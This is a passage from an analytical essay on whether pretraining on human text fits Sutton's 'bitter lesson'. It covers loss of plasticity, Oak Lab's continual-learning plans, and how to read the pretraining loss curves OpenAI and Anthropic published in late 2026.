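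Even if the world is too big to learn in advance, a model can use new knowledge without storing it in its parameters, for example by reading notes about a client. Karpathy counts such notes, and learning from examples in the prompt, as forms of learning during use. Silver and Sutton in effect do the same when they say in a footnote that a reinforcement learner may adapt "by any means", including in context. Their footnote is hard to reconcile with Sutton's later insistence that language models do not learn at all once in use.

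Javed gives examples of where notes might fail. Some people lose the sense of where their limbs are and cannot walk, but learn to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet. Such a change seems to require new parameters. Javed accepts that the programming tool Cursor updates one of its models after release, using data pooled from many users, but a single user still can't teach a personal copy something specific.

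### Networks that stop learning

Developers could keep training a model after release, but this has two known problems. New data can overwrite what the network learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The network can also become worse at learning anything new, which is called loss of plasticity.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, tested for the second problem in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). In their simplest experiment, they trained a network on 1,200 pictures to tell two categories apart, such as cats and houses. They tested it on 200 other pictures, then trained it on a new pair of categories. The pairs were random, so the tasks did not get harder, and a falling score meant that the network was learning less well.

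| Test | Standard training | With continual backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| A long series of image pairs | Up to 88% correct on early tasks, but close to or below a simple linear network by the 2,000th | Best of the methods tested, with no lasting decline |
| Image categories added five at a time, up to 100 | Accuracy 5% lower than a network retrained from scratch | No loss of plasticity |
| Simulated ant, with friction changing every 2 million steps | Walked well until the first change, then worse and worse | Little or no loss |
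| Simulated ant, with constant friction | Improved for about 3 million steps, then collapsed | Still improving at 50 million steps |

The last result shows that networks can fail even when the environment stays the same, because the data the ant learns from changes with its behaviour. In the failing networks, many artificial neurons had become inactive or nearly identical to others.

Continual backpropagation replaces the least useful units. It keeps a running score for each unit, the strength of the unit's output multiplied by the total strength of its outgoing connections. From time to time, it gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming connections and sets its outgoing connections to zero, so that the replacement does not disturb what the network already does. New units are exempt from replacement until they have had time to become useful. In one layer of 512 units, the algorithm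 made about one replacement every 200 training steps.

These experiments are strong evidence that standard training can fail when it goes on for long enough, but weaker evidence about language models, which required too much compute to include. Dohare and colleagues estimated that a systematic study takes a thousand to ten thousand times as much compute as training one network. Simpler remedies sometimes worked as well, including a penalty on large weights, which kept networks learning through at least 5,000 image pairs. In another test, on scrambled pictures of handwritten digits, the smallest networks lost the most plasticity and the largest still lost some, so larger networks may be part of the solution.

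### Oak Lab

In 2026 Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, the AI company of the programmer John Carmack, to found Oak Lab. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that the lab's algorithms learn from a stream of experience without storing or replaying data. Sutton and Javed eventually want to build a trillion-parameter agent that learns and plans while running on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

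Sutton described the design in *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a conference talk. Every part of the agent keeps learning, and the agent forms its own abstractions. Each weight has its own step size, which determines how much a new example can change that weight. If most step sizes are tiny, new examples leave most of the network's knowledge intact. Sutton thinks that combining this with the continual creation of new units would cure catastrophic forgetting. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, the lab reported in its first research post that a method of this type found the real pattern in noisy data, while standard training fit the noise.

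An agent of this kind also needs a way to learn when rewards are rare. Sutton proposes temporal difference learning, in which the agent keeps predicting how things will turn out. Suppose a chess program estimates a 50 percent chance of winning, then captures a piece and raises its estimate to 60 percent. The increase immediately reinforces the capture, long before the game ends. The agent also learns a model of what its actions do, using everything it observes and not just rewards. This would address Ord's complaint that RL training yields so little information. But Patel reports that researchers tried the crudest equivalent with language models, training them on every token they observe, and found that it didn't work very well.

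None of this has yet produced a rival to a leading language model. Javed told Sequoia Capital that just storing a trillion parameters would probably take more than 20 watts today, and that the new methods cannot be added to an existing model because a model has to learn with them from the start. Sutton's timetable relies on Moore's law. If computation per watt doubles every 18 months, it improves a hundredfold in ten years, so an agent that needed 2,000 watts now would need 20 then, but he has not shown that 2,000 watts would be enough now.

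Sutton's criticism has also broadened. In April 2025 he and Silver wrote that current technology, with well-chosen algorithms, was already a sufficient foundation. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab* reports that by the time he founded the lab, he was calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of fundamentally new ideas. Silver has also started a company, Ineffable Intelligence. *Era of Experience* (2026) puts its first funding round at around $1 billion, so learning from experience is not necessarily a cheap alternative to scale.

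### Imitation as a starting point

Most of Sutton's critics agree with him that future systems will learn mainly from experience, but disagree about where to begin. Patel borrows Sutskever's comparison of training text to fossil fuel, which will run out but took industry from water wheels to solar panels. Similarly, AlphaGo started from human games and still beat the best human players, and AlphaZero surpassed it using much more compute.

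Patel also argues that nobody knows how to train a model from scratch by RL to solve olympiad problems or write whole applications. Arithmetic supports his argument, since an untrained model that picks at random from 50,257 tokens has about one chance in 10⁴⁷ of producing a particular ten-token answer. Pretraining makes some attempts succeed, which gives RL something to reinforce.

Sutton's favourite counterexample is the squirrel, which learns about the world without examples of correct behaviour. Karpathy replies that animals do not start from scratch. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, far too soon to have learned how by trial and error. Evolution provided most of that ability, and Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution", a practical substitute for a process that nobody can repeat.

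Sutton told Patel, as he had argued in 2019, that building a system on human knowledge could work in principle but that researchers become too attached to the knowledge. Javed similarly thinks that today's large laboratories are not in a position to follow a path on which results get worse before they get better. Yet these laboratories took up RL training quickly once it began to produce results. Javed also told Sequoia Capital that any amount of pretraining was fine, and that the big disagreement was over whether a model goes on learning afterwards. On this view, a language model could be the first stage of the agent Oak Lab wants to build.

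### New theorems

The Decoder also reports that in June 2026 Sutton said generative AI could imitate but not evaluate its own outputs, and so could not make real discoveries. Three months later, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, the equivalent of one agent working for a century, and that a computer checked it. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) describes how in October the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and the model solved or made progress on 372 of them.

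These results refute the claim that systems built on language models cannot discover anything, and show that starting with human text does not confine a system to what people already know. Sutton could reply that mathematics provides what he says is missing elsewhere. A proof checker can evaluate each attempt, and the rules are exact, so an agent does not have to learn what its actions will do. The achievement would then be closer to AlphaProof's, or AlphaZero's in Go, than to imitation.

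The results do not show how much the agents' human text, large-scale search and way of checking their work each contributed. Nobody has published a comparison with similar agents that lacked the text. The human contribution to the Navier–Stokes proof is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. A proof also provides little evidence about whether an agent could learn a job over several years, or discover something in a laboratory where each experiment takes a month.

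### Which side can claim the lesson

Sutton's 2019 argument compares one method with another, so how it applies to language models depends on the alternative. They are a general method that beat the hand-written rules earlier programs used for language. Sutton agrees, and told Patel that he found their success surprising but gratifying. But language models rely on human knowledge when compared with an agent that learns everything from its own experience. Such agents have so far succeeded mainly in games, simulations and other narrow tasks, and Silver and Sutton concede that earlier ones never progressed to open-ended problems.

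Sutton has also widened what he means by human knowledge. In 2019 he criticised knowledge that researchers build into a program, and he counted speech recognition as a victory for learning even though the winning systems had learned from recordings of people. By that standard, language models fit the bitter lesson unless the training text itself counts as built-in knowledge. There is a good reason to count it, since text is limited in a way that experience is not, but doing so adds to the original argument. Karpathy compromises by calling language models "practically" but not "platonically" bitter lesson pilled.

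Both sides can therefore cite the essay in their favor, so it doesn't settle the dispute. Sutton told Patel that the lesson was an observation about 70 years of history and might not hold for the next 70. A better test would be to pretrain one of two agents on human data, then give both the same growing amount of experience in a setting without exact rules, such as robotics. If the agent without pretraining overtook the other, as AlphaGo Zero did, Sutton would be right about language models. If the pretrained agent kept its lead at every feasible scale, pretraining would be worthwhile, whatever the lesson implies about the very long run.

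## November and December 2026: what the labs' published loss curves show

Sutton objects mainly to pretraining. For several years nobody outside the leading laboratories could tell whether pretraining was still getting better, because developers treated the losses of their largest models as trade secrets. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's losses from GPT-3.5 onwards, and on 4 December Kaplan replied with the equivalent curve for Anthropic. Pachocki acknowledged that the data would help OpenAI's competitors, but thought it more urgent for developers to agree on safety measures, including limits on development based partly on loss.

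The figures bear on the first two premises of the case for scale, which are that loss keeps falling and that lower loss gives models useful abilities.

### OpenAI's measurements

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 pretrained models on the same code from its own codebase, which it had held back from training. Aubard (2026) reports in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* that the loss was about 0.99 nats for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and that recent models have gone below 0.8. Pachocki connects the company's new results in mathematics with an unnamed model whose loss is about 0.76.

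The three models have perplexities of 2.69, 2.48 and 2.14, which means the typical probability they gave to the correct next token was 37, 40 and 47 percent. Their losses are much lower than the 1.97 nats estimated for Chinchilla, but the two sets of figures cannot be compared directly, largely because code is easier to predict than prose. Code has a strict grammar, and programmers usually repeat a variable's name within a few lines of introducing it.

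Nobody knows the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code. Pachocki extrapolates to a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but says he does not know what abilities a model would have at that loss.

The improvement was uneven. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4 on this measure, although OpenAI released it almost three years later. The loss began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3, in February 2026.

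### How much is 0.15 nats?

The fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 can look trivial or enormous, depending on the measure. It is a 16 percent reduction, and it raised the typical probability of the correct token by a factor of e^0.15, or 1.16. The probability of a whole passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so over 1,000 tokens this factor compounds to e^150, or about 10⁶⁵.

That number describes the same improvement as the 16 percent and is no better a guide to usefulness. Even the later model gives a typical passage of this length a probability of only e^(−760), because a programmer could have written so many other things. File size is a more practical measure. A compression program would need about 1,313 bits to store the passage using GPT-4's probabilities and 1,096 using the later model's.

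What would such an improvement cost in compute? Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05 gives

(0.91 / 0.76)^(1/0.05) = 1.197^20 ≈ 37,

so the later model would need 37 times GPT-4's compute. This is only an illustration. Kaplan and colleagues measured the exponent on web text with much smaller models, and code may have a different one. An exponent of 0.07 would reduce the answer to 13 times, and one of 0.03 would raise it to about 400. The calculation also assumes that OpenAI changed nothing except scale, which is certainly false.

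It also leaves out the irreducible loss. The corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.178 applies to the reducible loss, so the result depends on the irreducible loss assumed.

| Assumed irreducible loss | Reducible loss at 0.91 | Reducible loss at 0.76 | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 7 times |
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 13 times |
| 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 41 times |
| 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 125 times |

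Any of these floors is compatible with the published losses.

### A sevenfold change of pace

Two days after OpenAI published its figures, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to them for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They left out OpenAI's newest internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.15 nats would have taken almost seven years at the earlier rate and takes less than a year at the later one.

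The ratio of 7.1 calls for some caution because the second line covers less than a year of models and the first averages two very different periods. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone lowered the loss by 0.08 nats, more than the first line falls in three years. After that, the loss barely changed until 2026, except with GPT-4.5. A closer description would be one large drop, a long plateau and then several more drops in quick succession.

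A backlog of research may have ended the plateau. In *gw's Shortform*, an anonymous post on LessWrong, gw (2026) recalls that OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw calls it common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. Once it had solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated improvements and also use computing power that it couldn't previously put into a larger pretraining run. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, enough time for a large training run of three to four months, and criticises METR for leaving this explanation out.

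If gw is right, the steep line partly reflects progress that would otherwise have appeared during the plateau. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the autumn of 2026, the loss fell by an average of about 0.04 nats a year. That average is a better basis for a forecast than either fitted rate if OpenAI has now used up its backlog. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take a year and a half at 0.04 a year, but less than five months at 0.156.

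Compute probably contributed, but steady growth in compute does not bend a loss curve. Fivefold annual growth, Epoch AI's estimate for leading language models, would lower a loss of 0.91 by about 0.07 nats in a year under Kaplan and colleagues' exponent. OpenAI's loss fell less than a third as fast as that before February and more than twice as fast afterwards. For compute alone to explain both rates, OpenAI would have had to multiply its compute by about 1.6 a year during the plateau and then by about 43 a year. A company with unused capacity in reserve could make such a jump once, but not every year.

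AI-assisted research is a third possibility. METR judged in October that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. OpenAI presumably had some of the same help. But Pachocki seems to expect the largest effects later. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

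The backlog is the best-supported explanation for the start of the fall because it fits the date and also explains the plateau. The evidence is still thin, with only one executive's description and outsiders' estimates of how long training takes. This explanation also doesn't rule out the other two causes, since AI tools could have helped OpenAI's researchers clear the backlog, and the unused compute is part of gw's own account.

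### Could the bend be an artefact?

Toby Ord suspected that the shape of OpenAI's curve came partly from how the company measured it. One concern is that the loss was measured on code. Developers now concentrate on programming and train their models on more code than they used to. A model trained on a larger share of code will predict code better even if it has improved at nothing else, so its loss on code would exaggerate its general progress.

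In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on three mixtures of data, one of web text, one of code and one of miscellaneous material. The losses on the three mixtures correlated strongly, and the study's main result hardly depended on which one Ivanov used. This makes it less likely that code is a misleading test, but the evidence is indirect, because OpenAI may have changed its training data more abruptly than the developers of open models did. Losses for the same 13 models on ordinary prose would settle the question.

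Another weakness is that the test is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the bend is an artefact but notes that OpenAI admitted it had little held-out data. Every model was tested on the same text, so an unusually hard or easy sample would affect them all similarly. A small sample is a bigger problem if it happens to consist of a few kinds of program that recent training data cover especially well.

Changes in the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could also distort the curve. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for GPT-4o's new tokenizer, which has a larger vocabulary than GPT-4's. A larger vocabulary tends to produce fewer, longer tokens, and longer tokens are harder to predict. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of about 0.904 nats per token would be equivalent to 0.859 per old token. The improvement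 over GPT-4 would then be about 0.05 nats instead of the uncorrected 0.006.

Such an error would make the plateau look flatter than it was and so exaggerate the contrast with 2026. It would not produce the steep fall itself unless OpenAI had changed its tokenizer again. Researchers can avoid the problem by dividing the total loss by the number of bytes or characters, which stays the same however the tokenizer splits the text.

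A developer can change the loss without changing what a model can do. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns a probability of zero to any token containing that letter, so a single Z in the test makes its loss infinite, though it might be extremely capable. They also ask how to treat a model trained to predict several tokens at once or to fill in hidden ones. Such a model might do badly on a next-token prediction test for reasons unrelated to its abilities.

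### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's figures begin with Claude 1 in 2023. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes the last three points as unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than the earlier models and scored considerably higher on Anthropic's measure of general ability than Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model.

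A steep fall late in 2026 is therefore not unique to OpenAI, which is weak evidence against explaining everything by that company's delays. But the two curves are not fully independent. Anthropic also used code from its own codebase, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains, so a shift towards training on code could affect both. Because the test data differ, only the slopes can be compared.

### Where loss and ability part

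According to oaoage, Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to make a point about what the losses don't measure.

| Model | Loss (nats) | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points, equal to nearly three years of progress at the pace before April 2024. Epoch AI's own version of the index puts o3 at 147, so the gap does not depend on whose version is used. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but they score 130, 133 and 140.

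Pretraining loss describes a model before RL training and long reasoning. GPT-4o and o1 have identical losses, as we would expect if OpenAI started both from the same pretrained network. If it did, comparing them shows how much later training can add, and isn't evidence that better pretraining fails to help. Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 is a fairer test of pretraining, because both answer without long reasoning. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 nats lower and its score was 10 points higher.

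Research on open models supports the same distinction. Across models from different developers, average benchmark scores rise almost linearly as the number of bits needed to store each character of text falls. Loss is also a better predictor than parameter count or training compute of how well models learn from examples in their prompts. Kaplan likewise considers loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining.

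Forecasting the score on a single test is much harder. In a multiple-choice exam, the model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability, while the loss depends only on the probability of the correct option. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 30 percent and its closest rival 28 percent. After further training, the correct option rises to 35 percent and the rival to 40 percent. The loss on this question has fallen from 1.20 to 1.05, yet the model now gets it wrong. Loss can also fall because a model becomes more confident about answers it already had right, which does not raise its score.

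Averaging over many questions and tests removes much of this noise, so loss can track a broad index well and still be of little use for predicting a particular ability. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Pachocki's uncertainty about a loss of 0.70 is the same problem developers had with GPT-3.

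### Progress at a fixed loss

Ivanov's main question was how fast models improve when their pretraining loss stays the same. The study covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. For each, Ivanov took the loss of the underlying pretrained network, adjusted for differences between tokenizers and measured on text that appeared after the training data ended. Ivanov then fitted a formula of the form

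ECI = a − b × loss + c × release date,

where a, b and c are constants. The constant c is the annual gain for models with equal loss. It came out at 6.9 points, with a 95 percent interval of 4.8 to 9.0.

The best open-weight reasoning models as a group gained 13.3 points a year. Ability at a fixed loss therefore rose 52 percent as fast (interval 35 to 75 percent). Roughly half the progress came with lower loss, and the rest came from something else, such as better RL training or longer reasoning.

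The formula explains 90 percent of the variation in scores, but it is based on only 19 models, several of which come from the same laboratories and share methods. Release date also stands in for everything that changed over those 18 months. If developers became better at preparing models for the benchmarks in the index, that would count as progress at a fixed loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

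OpenAI's history suggests that the share can vary widely. GPT-4 scores 126 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-5.2 Pro scores 155. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly fell between the two models, so nearly all of those 29 points must have come from something else. The 52 percent is an average for one group of models over a year and a half, so treating it as a constant would be a mistake.

The dates when the two measures sped up are even further apart. In Epoch AI's data, the ECI began to rise faster in April 2024, during OpenAI's plateau, but OpenAI's loss did not begin its steep fall until February 2026. The index showed no change similar to the sevenfold change in the loss over the following months. The record ECI score rose from 155.1 in December 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year, much the same rate as in the two years before.

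Delay may explain part of this, because RL training and testing take time, and the models with the lowest losses came out after June or are still unreleased. OpenAI's results in mathematics suggest that these models are considerably stronger. But while a lower loss is good evidence that one pretrained model is better than another, it is much weaker evidence of how much better, so "seven times as fast" applies only to the loss.

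### Loss by date and loss by compute

Raschka took OpenAI's chart as confirmation that pretraining was still improving, and the chart does refute the strongest version of the reports from late 2024. But Raschka also wanted to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Both companies plotted loss against time, while a scaling law relates loss to compute, so their curves can't confirm or contradict a scaling law or show how much compute the improvement took.

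Two developers could publish identical curves of loss against time, both falling from 0.91 to 0.76 in three and a half years. One might use 37 times as much compute and change nothing else, while the other uses three times as much along with better data and algorithms. The first would have followed Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, with its diminishing returns. The second would have made most of its progress by finding a way to reduce loss with less compute, contrary to the fourth premise of the case for scale, which is that no such way exists.

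Anthropic may be closer to the second. 机器之心 also reports that Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect and a co-author of the 2020 scaling laws paper, said people tend to overestimate the compute behind its models. According to him, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. That ceiling is only about five times the estimate for GPT-4, whereas fivefold growth every year would have reached 125 times that estimate after three years. McCandlish gave no figures for individual models, so nobody can match the models to the points on Anthropic's curve.

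OpenAI's GPT-4.5 allows one rough check of Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, because Ord put its compute at ten times that of earlier models. If GPT-4 is the starting point, the law predicts a drop in loss from 0.91 to 0.81, but GPT-4.5's actual loss was 0.876. An irreducible loss could explain such a small improvement, but with the corrected Chinchilla exponent, the irreducible loss would have to be about 0.81, and later models have already gone well below that.

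So the models of 2026 do not seem to lie on a continuation of the curve from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Better methods or more code in the training data could have moved them to a lower curve. GPT-4.5 may also have done better than its loss suggests. If it used GPT-4o's tokenizer, and that tokenizer produces 5 percent fewer tokens than the old one, its loss would equal 0.83 per old token, much closer to the prediction.
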